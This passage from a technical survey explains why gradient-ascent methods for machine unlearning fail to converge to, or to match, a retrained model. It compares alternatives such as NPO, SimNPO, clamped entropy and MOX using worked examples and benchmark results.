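Researchers who trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) met the same instability on a larger scale. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish that data from real data. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014, and much of the work over the next few years aimed to make it train reliably.

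Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the two-parameter game above, calling it the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator produces a single value θ, and the discriminator's score is ψ times its input. They proved that simultaneous steps move away from the solution at every learning rate, and observed that alternating steps settle into a cycle. The discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches the real data, so it pushes the generator past them. Even when the generator matches the data exactly, nothing pushes the slope back to zero, so the generator moves away again.

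Their remedy is a gradient penalty, which adds

(γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D‖² over the real data

to the discriminator's loss, where ∇D is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. In the Dirac-GAN this is (γ/2)ψ², and the eigenvalues of the gradient flow near the solution become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼)

A flow eigenvalue s corresponds to a factor of |1 + ηs| per simultaneous step. With η = 0.1, the slowest-shrinking direction behaves as follows:

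| Penalty γ | Factor per step | Approximate distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.95 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.08 |

At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. A much larger penalty slows convergence again, because it keeps the discriminator so close to zero that the generator receives only a small gradient.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that the penalty also makes larger GANs converge if training starts close enough to a solution, the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and some regularity conditions hold. In experiments on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images of faces, training without the penalty soon produced only a narrow range of images, while training with it remained stable. Adding random noise to the inputs stabilises the Dirac-GAN in a similar way.

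Other popular remedies of the period did worse on the Dirac-GAN. Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017 training the two networks on different time scales, with a proof that assumed the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption, and Mescheder and colleagues found that the method did not help there. Wasserstein GANs, which limit the discriminator's slope, also fail with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step. The best discriminator jumps from ψ = −1 to ψ = 1 when θ crosses zero, and a few gradient steps are not enough to make that change.

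Damping through the optimiser leaves the opponent's objective unchanged. A gradient penalty weakens the opponent during training, and a later attacker has no reason to use one. Optimistic steps avoid this problem, as do Shugart and Altschuler's negative step sizes from 2025. Shugart and Altschuler showed that two steps of their method approximate consensus optimisation, an earlier technique for training GANs in which both players also descend on the squared length of the gradient. Their proof for nonlinear convex-concave problems needs a randomised schedule and applies to the best point visited, which may not be the last. For two players that are general networks, Shugart and Altschuler claim convergence only near a solution and with arbitrarily small steps.

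## Why a stable run can still end at the wrong model

Convergence means only that a run has settled at a stationary point of its objective. If the goal is to match the retrained model, the objective R − ρF, where R is the retain loss and F is the forget loss, generally has its minimum elsewhere. The retrained model minimises R, so ∇R is zero there and the gradient of the objective is −ρ∇F. This is zero only if ∇F is also zero at that model. Otherwise, a run that started at the retrained model would move away from it, however small ρ was.

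### Random forget sets

The mismatch is easiest to see when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so for that model they are no different from test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make this precise with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value:

P(|A(test) − A(forget)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

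Here A is the retrained model's accuracy and m is the number of forget examples. With 500 examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by ten percentage points or more is below 1 in 10,000. With ten examples, the bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on that chance.

Suppose an image classifier retrained without the forget images gets 90% of test images right. It should also get about 90% of 500 randomly chosen forget images right. The original model trained on those images and may get all of them right, so the correct change is a drop of about ten points. If ascent pushes accuracy on the forget images down to 40%, either the model now fails on unseen images of the same kind, or it has learned to single out the forget images and so still carries information about the data it was supposed to lose.

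*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) reports the retrained model's accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as 94.0% on random forget sets of 200 digits and 90.7% on test digits. Accuracy was probably slightly higher on the forget sets because the "retraining" continued from the original model instead of starting from scratch.

### Comparing a hundred models with a hundred others

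The initial weights and the order of the batches are random, so there is no single retrained model to match. Georgiev, Park and colleagues proposed the KL divergence of margins (KLoM) to account for this. A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. To compute KLoM, researchers unlearn the forget set from 100 models and train another 100 on the retain set alone. For each example, they calculate the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of margins. A value of zero means that the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution of margins on that example.

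Mavrothalassitis and colleagues applied KLoM to ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They summarised each set of images by the 95th percentile of its scores, so a method could not do well by matching only the easy images. They needed about 80 models per group for the distributions to stabilise.

The experiments used nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three sets were random, and the other six contained images that lay far along the first or second principal component of a matrix estimating how much each training image influences the predictions on the others. Plain ascent was tested with 35 combinations of learning rate and duration, and ascent followed by descent on the retain set was tested with 48 combinations of settings. The reported results cover every combination, not only the best.

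Although most runs barely changed the model or broke it, the results depended heavily on the forget set:

- In the illustrated comparison, no run showed any sign of unlearning the most influential images, those along the first component.
- On random images, some runs of plain ascent came closer to the retrained models on the forget set, but the models deteriorated significantly elsewhere.
- On images along the second component, some runs that included descent improved the forget score without breaking the model. Unlearning 0.2% of the training data this way cost about a quarter as much as retraining.

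With ten random images, a few runs of plain ascent seemed to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because identifying those runs required the retrained models. Picking the best of 35 runs after seeing the scores also makes almost any method look better than it is.

The choice of dataset can also make a method that does almost nothing appear to succeed. MNIST has so many near-duplicate digits that deleting 10% of its images hardly changes the model. Before any unlearning, the original models' KLoM was 1.79 on the forget set and 1.65 on the retain set. These results are a reason for caution about the random-set experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

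### When doing nothing is better

A model with one parameter w shows how descent-ascent can converge smoothly yet do only harm. Suppose the training set contains 100 examples of the same kind, 90 in the retain set and 10 in the forget set. Following Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, let the loss on each example be e^(−w) and add a ridge penalty of (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.01.

The average loss over all 100 examples is e^(−w), and so is the average over the 90 retained ones. The original and retrained models therefore minimise the same function, and their common solution satisfies

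w e^w = 1/λ = 100

The Lambert function W, by definition, solves such equations, so w = W(100), or about 3.39. Nothing needs to change, because the remaining 90 examples support the same conclusion as all 100 did.

Descent-ascent subtracts the average forget loss from the average retain loss. The two cancel, leaving only the penalty, so gradient flow gives dw/dt = −0.01w and the parameter shrinks from 3.39 towards 0. If w is read as a score for the correct answer, the probability of that answer falls from 0.97 towards 0.5, for the retained examples as well as the forgotten ones. Every step takes the model further from the retrained one, so early stopping can only limit the harm. A smaller ρ also only limits the harm, with the run ending at 2.86 for ρ = 0.5 and at 3.30 for ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 1, the two losses would cancel with any other loss function too.

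The same formula applies to a dataset with two unrelated kinds of example, each controlled by its own parameter. The table shows its results for 90 retain and 10 forget examples, again with λ = 0.01 and ρ = 1.

| Kind | Retain examples | Forget examples | Original w | Retrained w | Descent-ascent w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80 | 5 | 3.26 | 3.29 | 2.68 |
| Rare | 10 | 5 | 2.01 | 1.81 | no minimum |

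Deleting the forget set makes the common kind a slightly larger share of the data, so retraining raises its parameter, but descent-ascent lowers it. In the same run, descent-ascent first moves the rare kind's parameter in the right direction, but then passes the retrained value of 1.81 and never stops. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analysed kinds that partly overlap, and found numerically that descent-ascent moves the wrong way for a wide range of overlaps and set sizes.

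### Damage that later training does not repair

Fine-tuning on the retain set after the ascent has finished fixes the problem in the one-parameter model, because the retain objective has a single minimum. It fails in an example that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built, where the objective has several minima.

The data are 14 examples at four points on a line: five negative at x = −1, four positive at x = 1, one negative at x = 3 and four positive at x = 4. The classifier has two parameters, which multiply x and x². The original model labels everything to the right of some threshold as positive, so it misclassifies only the negative example at x = 3.

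Suppose the model must now forget two of the four examples at x = 4. Retraining on the remaining 12 keeps the same rule, which gets 11 of them right. Under descent-ascent, the two forgotten examples exactly cancel the two retained at x = 4. The best rule for the other ten examples labels only a band around x = 1 as positive. It gets all ten right but misclassifies both retained examples at x = 4, so it gets 10 of 12 right.

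The band rule is a local minimum of the loss, so gradient descent on the retain set stays there if it starts there, even though a better solution exists. A different ρ would avoid this problem in this example, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that a similar example exists for any fixed ρ.

### How far the outputs end up from retraining

Zhao and colleagues worked out the distance between gradient difference and retraining exactly, for linear regression with squared error and a ridge penalty. They measure it in the model's outputs, because models with similar losses or similar parameters can still make different predictions. With both losses divided by the total number of examples n, the gap on any data a is

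(ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n)K_ff)⁻¹ e

The vector e contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set. The matrices K, called leverage matrices, are

K_af = X_a H⁻¹ X_fᵀ

where the rows of X_a and X_f are the inputs in data a and in the forget set, and H is the Hessian of the penalised retain loss. Two cases matter most:

- K_ff, the forget self-leverage, is large when the forget examples depend on directions that the retain data barely constrain. It controls how much the inverse matrix amplifies the errors.
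- K_rf, the retain cross-leverage, controls how much of the amplified push reaches the outputs on the retain set.

The formula holds only if ρ times the largest eigenvalue of K_ff is less than n. This is another form of the curvature threshold for a minimum. In the earlier example with R = ½θ² and F = ¼(θ − 1)², the retrained model is at θ = 0 and K_ff/n is 0.5. The formula gives gaps of −0.33, −1 and −19 for ρ = 0.5, 1 and 1.9, which match the stationary points found there. Training is stable at all three values of ρ, but none leads to the retrained model. The gap is zero only if ρ is zero or the retrained model's errors have no effect through K, for instance because it predicts the forget set perfectly.

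Ascent starts in the right direction more often in this account than in the Lambert example, partly because the conventions differ. Zhao and colleagues keep dividing by n after the deletion, so the fixed ridge penalty has slightly more weight when fewer examples remain. For the 90 and 10 identical examples, their convention puts the original model at W(100) = 3.39, the retrained model at W(90) = 3.30 and gradient difference with ρ = 1 at W(80) = 3.21. The run starts towards the retrained model, then overshoots it by about the distance it needed to move.

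For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues replaced the inputs in the formula with the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the retrained model. They tested this on a small MNIST network and on a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 images from fixed features. For gradient difference and two damped variants, the predicted gaps correlated with the actual gaps at 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set and 0.72 to 0.97 on the retain set. The predicted sizes of the gaps were less accurate, with relative errors of 25% to 84%.

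These tests started at the retrained model, with ρ at a tenth of the stability limit, whereas real unlearning starts at the original model. An MNIST run that started at the original model converged to a different stationary point, and the correlation on the forget set was about zero. The formula explains why a minimum near the retrained model is still the wrong one, but it does not predict where an ordinary run will end.

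Another experiment trained networks to forget all the examples of one digit. Four methods ended with nearly the same forget loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, and 0% accuracy on that digit. But the difference between their outputs and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, to 0.509 for a method that projects gradients. For the gradient difference method, it was 0.038.

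SimNPO came closest to the retrained model because the weight on its forget term had fallen to about 0.0001, leaving little more than ordinary gradient descent on the retain set. The retrained model was the product of 500 steps of the same descent from the same starting point, so a close match was to be expected. Swapping the settings that control how quickly the forget terms fade in SimNPO and negative preference optimisation also swapped the two methods' behaviour.

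With ρ chosen for each forget set from the largest eigenvalue of K_ff, training was stable on all 330 sets. However, ρ averaged about 0.001, so the runs provide little evidence about the stronger ascent that developers often use.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the leverage of TOFU examples on a one-billion-parameter Llama model before any unlearning. For retain examples, the rank correlation between estimated leverage and how much unlearning disturbed the example was 0.26 to 0.49. For forget examples it was 0.14 to 0.29, except with negative preference optimisation on the 1% split, where there was no correlation. An example's loss or gradient size, which takes much less computation, predicted the disturbance about as well.

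### No common stopping point

Developers can't solve the overshoot by stopping at the right forget loss, because they don't know what that loss is for each example. Each forget example has its own target, which is the loss it would have under a retrained model. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem.

For some text, the target loss is barely above the starting loss. If the task is to forget the Harry Potter books, a model retrained without them may still predict a sentence about a man making telephone calls and shouting nearly as well, because it could come from another novel, but an invented name from the same page should become much harder to predict. Removing the books from the training data could also raise the loss on similar passages in the retain set, which training is meant to keep low.

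The one-example model shows why no single stopping time suits both kinds of forget example. Suppose two forget examples start at a score of 4, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98. A retrained model would give 0.75 for the one that resembles retained data and 0.05 for the other. Under gradient flow, ascent lowers both probabilities to 0.75 after 54.5 units of time and to 0.05 after 61.5. Whenever the developer stops, at least one probability is wrong. Georgiev and colleagues also found that under SCRUB, a popular unlearning algorithm, individual examples reached their targets at different iterations and many then overshot.

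Matching the retrained model's average loss does not ensure that a run ends at the right model. Zhao and colleagues tuned six methods on random MNIST forget sets until each had about the same forget loss as the retrained model, 0.17. Accuracy on those sets still ranged from 90% to 97%, compared with 94% for the retrained model.

### When one ascent step is enough

Some theory favours ascent. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single step of the right size can nearly reproduce retraining. Their proof starts from a known fact about classifiers trained on the logistic loss. If the model can fit all its training data, long training drives the direction of its parameters towards a solution that separates the two classes by a wide margin. In a linear model, that solution has the form

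w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is an example's input, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and λᵢ ≥ 0 is its contribution. The gradient of an example's loss is a multiple of yᵢxᵢ. One ascent step can therefore subtract exactly that example's contribution and leave the others alone.

Suppose the training set has two positive examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The solution is w = (1, 1), with both examples' contributions equal to 1. An ascent step to forget the second example, with a step size of about 3.72, gives w = (1, 0), the solution for the first example alone. Doubling the step size gives w = (1, −1), which misclassifies the second example.

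The result depends on the examples being almost at right angles to one another, so that removing one example's contribution hardly affects the others. For linear models, the theorem guarantees that the new parameters point in nearly the same direction as the retrained ones. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it guarantees only that their direction is close to that of some solution that nearly satisfies the optimality conditions on the retain set. The retrained parameters must also satisfy those conditions, but a network may have many solutions that do.

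The network theorem assumes that the inner product between any two inputs is at most 0.01/(4mn), for m examples and n hidden units. With ten examples and ten hidden units, the bound is 0.000025. This is very demanding, since two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03. The theorem also requires inputs of nearly equal length and a model trained almost to its limit.

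The Lambert example makes nearly the opposite assumptions, that all the training examples are identical and that the retained ones fully support what the model learned from the forgotten ones. In realistic data, some examples are nearly unique and others closely resemble many others in the set.

The step size must also be right. Melamed and colleagues trained a two-layer network on ten points in a thousand dimensions and found that results got worse the further the step size was from the prescribed value. To forget several examples at once, the theorem uses a separate coefficient for each. This is another case of the missing-targets problem, but here the original model's λᵢ determine the coefficients. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, ascent doesn't have to harm performance on new data when the inputs are drawn from two opposite clusters.

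### Guarantees without runaway ascent

For convex losses, developers can aim at the retrained model directly. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, use the fact that the original model θ₀ minimises R + F, where R and F are now sums over the examples. Hence ∇R(θ₀) = −∇F(θ₀), and their update is

θ ← θ − η[∇R(θ) − ∇R(θ₀) − ∇F(θ₀)]

The method still ascends the forget loss, but it computes the forget gradient only once, at the original model, so the push cannot grow as the forget loss rises. If the whole retain set is available, the last two terms cancel and the method is ordinary descent on R. In the quadratic example, where θ₀ = ⅓, the update converges to the retrained model, θ = 0, whereas gradient difference with ρ = 1 converges to −1.

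The correction becomes useful when the developer has only a small sample of the retain set. For squared error, the distance from the retrained parameters is at most a constant times

ωδ√(p/s)

Here ω is the fraction of the data to forget, δ is the distance between the best parameters for the two sets, p is the number of parameters and s is the sample size. Fitting a new model to the sample alone gives an error of order √(p/s). With ω = 0.1 and δ = 1, the correction makes the sample's contribution to the error about ten times smaller than fitting the sample alone does, ignoring constant factors. Xie and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can improve on their overall rate when ωδ is at most 1.

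Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, ask how accurate a model can be after provable deletion. They require that the probability of any outcome after unlearning differ by at most a factor of e^ε from its probability if the forgotten data had never been there. For n examples, m deletions and d parameters, the best possible excess loss on new data is roughly

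1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2))

up to factors that depend on the loss function. Retraining gives 1/n + (m/n)², with perfect deletion. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 deletions, those terms are 0.0001 and 0.01.

Only a large ε improves on this. The proposed algorithm then usually returns a model close to the original, and it meets the definition because it would occasionally return such a model without those data too. For a model with a million parameters, ε would have to be in the millions, which is a very weak guarantee. For any smaller ε, no method has a substantially better rate than retraining. According to Regehr and colleagues, continuing descent from the original model on the retain set achieves the same accuracy with somewhat less computation. These results don't carry over directly to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

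### Suppressing a whole domain

Most of these objections are weaker if the goal is poor performance on a domain rather than imitation of a retrained model. The retrained model may still have the ability the developer wants to remove, so a large gap between its outputs and the unlearned model's can be a sign of success. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues study only the removal of particular examples, although they expect some of their results to extend to concepts.

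A whole domain is also very different from a random sample. In the MNIST experiments, the retrained model's loss was about 0.33 on random forget sets but about 4.4 when the forget set was a whole digit. The retraining had started from a model that could recognise the digit, and further training on only the other nine digits removed most of that ability. Ascent therefore at least moves the loss in the same direction as retraining. The missing targets also matter less for a whole domain, because a developer can set one target for every question, such as the loss of random guessing.

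Harm to the retain set remains a problem under either goal. The output-gap formula suggests that the damage could be greater for a whole domain, because the gap grows with the retrained model's errors on the forget set. On MNIST, those errors were 4.6 times as large for a whole digit as for random sets, while the measures of leverage were only 1.3 to 1.6 times as large. Gradient difference shifted the retain outputs by 0.031 for a whole digit, compared with 0.009 for random sets.

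## Forget losses that stop pushing

Gradient ascent diverges because −F, where F is the forget loss, has no lower limit. Many later methods replace −F with another function, G, and minimise R + ρG, where R is the retain loss. These methods differ in whether G has a lower limit and whether the model can reach it.

| Choice of G | Floor | Where the model reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|
| −F (gradient ascent) | none | nowhere |
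| Unlikelihood, negative preference optimisation (NPO), SimNPO | 0 | only as the forget answer's score falls to minus infinity relative to the others |
| Truncated ascent, a fixed target distribution, clamped entropy | finite | at finite scores, where the gradient is zero |

Without a floor, we know only that each small enough step on G alone raises F. If G is smooth and has a floor, the descent lemma again limits the sum of the squared gradients, so the gradient tends to zero. If G approaches its floor only as the scores go to infinity, the scores can still drift forever, more and more slowly, as they do in ordinary training. If G reaches its floor at finite scores, forgetting can stop completely, and then only the retain loss moves the parameters.

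When a model is trained to answer "I don't know", the loss reaches zero only if that answer has a probability of 1, which would require infinite logits. If the target spreads probability over several tokens, the loss reaches its minimum at finite logits.

### Unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the loss to make language models less repetitive. In that use, the unwanted tokens are those that appear earlier in the text (*Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, 2021).

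One unlikelihood step of size η lowers the unwanted token's score by ηp, whereas an ascent step lowers it by η(1 − p). Unlikelihood therefore acts most strongly on high-probability tokens and fades as they become unlikely, which also reduces squeezing. In the earlier four-answer example, one ascent step on D, which had a probability of 0.05, raised the probability of the leading answer A from 0.60 to 0.708. One unlikelihood step of the same size raises it only to 0.607.

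### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from the DPO loss, −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)), by treating the forget answer as a rejected answer with no preferred alternative. Let p be the current model's probability for the whole forget answer and p_ref the original model's. Dropping r⁺ leaves −log σ(−β log(p/p_ref)). Since σ(−x) = 1/(1 + e^x), multiplying by 2/β gives

G = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

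The gradient is

∇G = [2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)] ∇log p

For a single answer, ∇log p is the gradient of −F, so NPO's update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by the weight in square brackets. This weight is 1 at the start, when p = p_ref, and approaches zero as the answer becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

The constant β determines how soon the weight fades. When the answer has become a thousand times less likely (p/p_ref = 0.001), the weight is 0.67 with β = 0.1 but 0.002 with β = 1.

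Because p is the product of the token probabilities, it falls quickly for long answers. A 50-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely when each token keeps 87% of its original probability. With β = 1, the weight is then about 0.002 and NPO has almost stopped, although the model may still produce the answer word for word. With β = 0.1, the weight gets that low only when each token has fallen to about a quarter of its original probability.

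The one-example model shows the difference in speed. The table gives the time under gradient flow to bring the score down from 2.

| Score reached | Probability of the answer | Ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 82 | 155 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 9,724 | 22,038 |
| −100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 109 | about 109,000 | about 10⁴³ | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

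NPO with β = 0.1 closely follows ascent until the answer is very unlikely, and slows down sharply only after that.

### The theorem on speed

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier makes this difference precise for a two-class logistic model trained by plain gradient descent on the forget set alone. It requires the inputs of the n forget examples to be linearly independent, with inner products of at most a constant divided by n and lengths between two positive constants. The starting parameters must also be bounded.

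Under ascent, the distance from the starting model after t steps of size η lies between two constant multiples of ηt/√n. Under NPO with η at most 1, it lies between

C√n log(1 + aηt/n) and C√n log(1 + bηt/n)

where a, b and C are positive constants that depend on β and the bounds above. The distance here is the length of the vector of changes in the forget examples' scores.

Both distances grow without limit, so the theorem guarantees slower divergence rather than convergence. It also doesn't cover a retain loss or AdamW, whose normalisation partly cancels a shrinking weight. With the usual settings, though, AdamW averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps, so in a TOFU run of 125 steps the large early gradients still keep later steps small.

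### NPO on TOFU

In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU experiments, three versions of NPO reached almost perfect forget quality on the 1% split with competitive utility. On the 5% split, only NPO-based methods exceeded the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. On the 10% split, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded it while keeping most of the model's utility. These comparisons use the epoch with each method's highest forget quality, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model. But the choice of epoch matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality levelled off after a few epochs while gradient ascent's collapsed.

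Zhang and colleagues then tried larger forget sets. NPO with a retain loss was the only method above the threshold when forgetting 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50%, with equal weights on the two terms, its forget quality fell to about 0.001. Raising the retain weight to 5 for the 50% split and 12 for a 90% split brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

A larger retain weight can improve forgetting as well as utility. On the 10% split, forget quality rose as the weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell as it increased further to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the outputs resemble the retrained model's fluent but wrong replies.

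Later comparisons are less favourable to NPO. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tested it with β = 0.1 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On the 10% split, NPO left the model with a utility of 0.39 and an average probability of 0.21 on the forget answers. Gradient difference did less damage and suppressed the answers further, with a utility of 0.44 and a probability of 0.05. NPO used three times the learning rate, which may explain some of the damage. The retrained model's probability was 0.12, so neither method matched it closely.

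On MUSE's news articles, Huang and colleagues report that models trained with NPO or plain ascent score zero on the knowledge they should have kept. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report 43.5 for NPO on the same scale, compared with 55.2 for their retrained model. Huang's group defines NPO without a retain loss, which probably accounts for much of the gap between the two NPO scores.

### SimNPO and damping each token

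*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NPO is wrong to measure progress relative to the original model. Every forget example starts with a weight of 1, however well the original model had memorised it, so the weights give no protection early in the run. NPO also pushes down the likelihood of every example, including those that need no further change.

Fan's group proposed SimNPO, which removes the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) writes the loss as

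G = −(2/β) log σ(−βℓ − γ)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and γ is an adjustable margin. With γ = 0, the weight on the gradient of ℓ is 2q^β/(1 + q^β), where q = e^ℓ is the typical probability of a token. With β = 1, an answer with q = 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.95 and one with q = 0.1 starts with 0.18. NPO would give both a weight of 1. A positive γ makes the weight fade later.

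On TOFU's 5% split, Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO came closer than NPO to the retrained model's truth ratios, and was clearly better on strongly memorised examples. Other results depend heavily on the settings. When Toufikuzzaman's group tested SimNPO on TOFU with β = 0.7, the model still assigned the forget answers an average probability of about 0.85 on all three splits. But on the Harry Potter books in MUSE, the same group found that SimNPO scored best overall among the existing methods.

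The weight can also be applied to each token separately. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's ascent gradient by p^α, where p is now that token's own probability. With α = 5, a token at 0.9 has a weight of 0.59 and a token at 0.5 has a weight of 0.03, so the method mostly stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen to one half. The paper also tests a version of NPO with per-token weights. Weighting tokens separately avoids the problem with long answers, because many small changes in other tokens no longer stop the loss from pushing down a token that the model still predicts confidently.

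### Stopping at a chosen level

The simplest loss with a finite stopping point is truncated ascent, −min(F, c), computed separately for each token or answer. Minimising it raises F until F reaches the cap c, where the gradient becomes zero. For a question with four options, setting c = log 4 stops training on that question once the probability of the correct option falls to 0.25. In the one-example model, this happens after 10.2 units of time. Since R cannot be negative, R − ρmin(F, c) cannot fall below −ρc.

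Capping only the average forget loss would be weaker than capping each answer's loss, because a few answers with enormous losses could raise the average to the cap before the model had forgotten the others. With a cap on each answer, however, the gradient jumps to zero at the threshold. If the retain loss pulls an answer's loss back below the cap, training can keep crossing the threshold, and only smaller steps will reduce the oscillation.

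A smoother alternative is to train the model towards a target distribution q. The cross-entropy −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ has gradient pᵢ − qᵢ with respect to the i-th score. This gradient is zero when the predictions match the target and changes sign when they overshoot it, so training corrects an overshoot, which truncated ascent does not do.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model towards uniform guessing by maximising the entropy of every next-token prediction on the forget set. It argues that developers cannot predict how a language model retrained without the forget set would answer, and that imitating one may be undesirable. GPT-4o classified 74% of the answers that TOFU's retrained model gave to the forget questions as hallucinations. A model that imitated such answers could state plausible falsehoods about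 a person who had asked for their data to be deleted.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that ascent does not reliably produce uncertainty. In the example with four answers, entropy fell from 1.03 to about 0.11 after five steps of ascent on D, because A had taken almost all the probability. The paper argues that maximising entropy over the full vocabulary takes too much computation, and proposes maximising it over only the K highest-scoring tokens.

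Maximising entropy starts slowly on strongly memorised tokens. The gradient of the entropy with respect to a score is −pᵢ(H + log pᵢ), where H is the entropy. If one of four answers has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the gradient on the leading answer's score has a magnitude of only about 0.06, compared with 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74 for cross-entropy with a uniform target. Both objectives have their optimum at the uniform distribution, but cross-entropy moves the model away from a memorised answer much faster.

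*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends the opposite, minimising entropy on forget questions. An attacker can ask the same question many times, and an answer with a 1% probability has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A model that always gives the same harmless reply leaks less this way. But a model that has memorised the secret also has low entropy, so the paper adds this loss to an unlearning method that first moves probability away from the secret.

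### Clamped entropy

Uniform guessing over a whole vocabulary is more uncertainty than most forgetting requires, and pursuing it keeps changing parameters that the model needs elsewhere. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues therefore stop at a chosen fraction τ of the maximum entropy:

G = max(0, τ log V − H)

V is again the vocabulary size, and the loss averages this quantity over the forget tokens. They set τ = 0.7. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log V is 10.37 and the threshold is 7.26, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 1,424 tokens. The gradient is exactly zero when a prediction's entropy is above the threshold. Any stationary point of R + ρG where every forget prediction is above the threshold is therefore also a stationary point of R.

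They also prove that the gradient of clamped entropy is at most (2B + log V)G₀ if the scores stay within ±B and change at a rate of at most G₀ as the parameters move. Under the same limit on the scores' rate of change, the gradient of plain ascent is at most √2·G₀. Both losses therefore have bounded gradients, and they differ in that the clamped gradient can become zero.

The correct answer can remain likely even when entropy is high. If the other 31,999 tokens share the remaining probability equally, the correct token can keep a probability of about 0.36 and still meet the threshold. It would then be by far the most likely token, and a model that always picks the most likely token would still output it. Developers should therefore check the probability of the answer as well as the entropy.

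### Memorising first, then moving backwards

Huang and colleagues' method, MOX, uses no forgetting term. It trains the model to memorise the forget set, then jumps α times as far in the opposite direction. During memorisation, it minimises the loss on the forget set plus the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The KL term is meant to keep the change specific to the forget set, so that reversing it does little other harm.

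The developer can choose the size of the jump after training. Computing five versions with different values of α took 4.7 seconds. The convergence theorem covers only the memorisation stage. For the jump, Huang's group relies on the model behaving almost linearly near its original parameters.

The method's best version on TOFU averages the extrapolated model with earlier models from the same run. It reached a forget quality of 0.068 and a utility of 0.653, compared with an original utility of 0.635. That forget quality was the highest in the paper's table, but it is only just above the 0.05 threshold.

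On MUSE's news articles, the best value of α depended on the measure:

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Privacy score (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| MOX, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

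With α = 1, recall and knowledge were close to those of the retrained model, but the privacy score still indicated that the articles had been in the training data. With α = 4, privacy improved and the model kept nearly all its other knowledge, but its knowledge of the forget set was far below that of a retrained model.

In the one-example model, the best-memorised answers move least, which suggests a further weakness. If the score starts at 2, descent for 49 units of time raises it to 4, and a jump with α = 4 then lowers the original score from 2 to −6. If the score starts at 10, the same training raises it by only 0.002, and the jump lowers the original score by less than 0.01. AdamW's normalisation should make this effect smaller in real training.

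### Too much forgetting or too little

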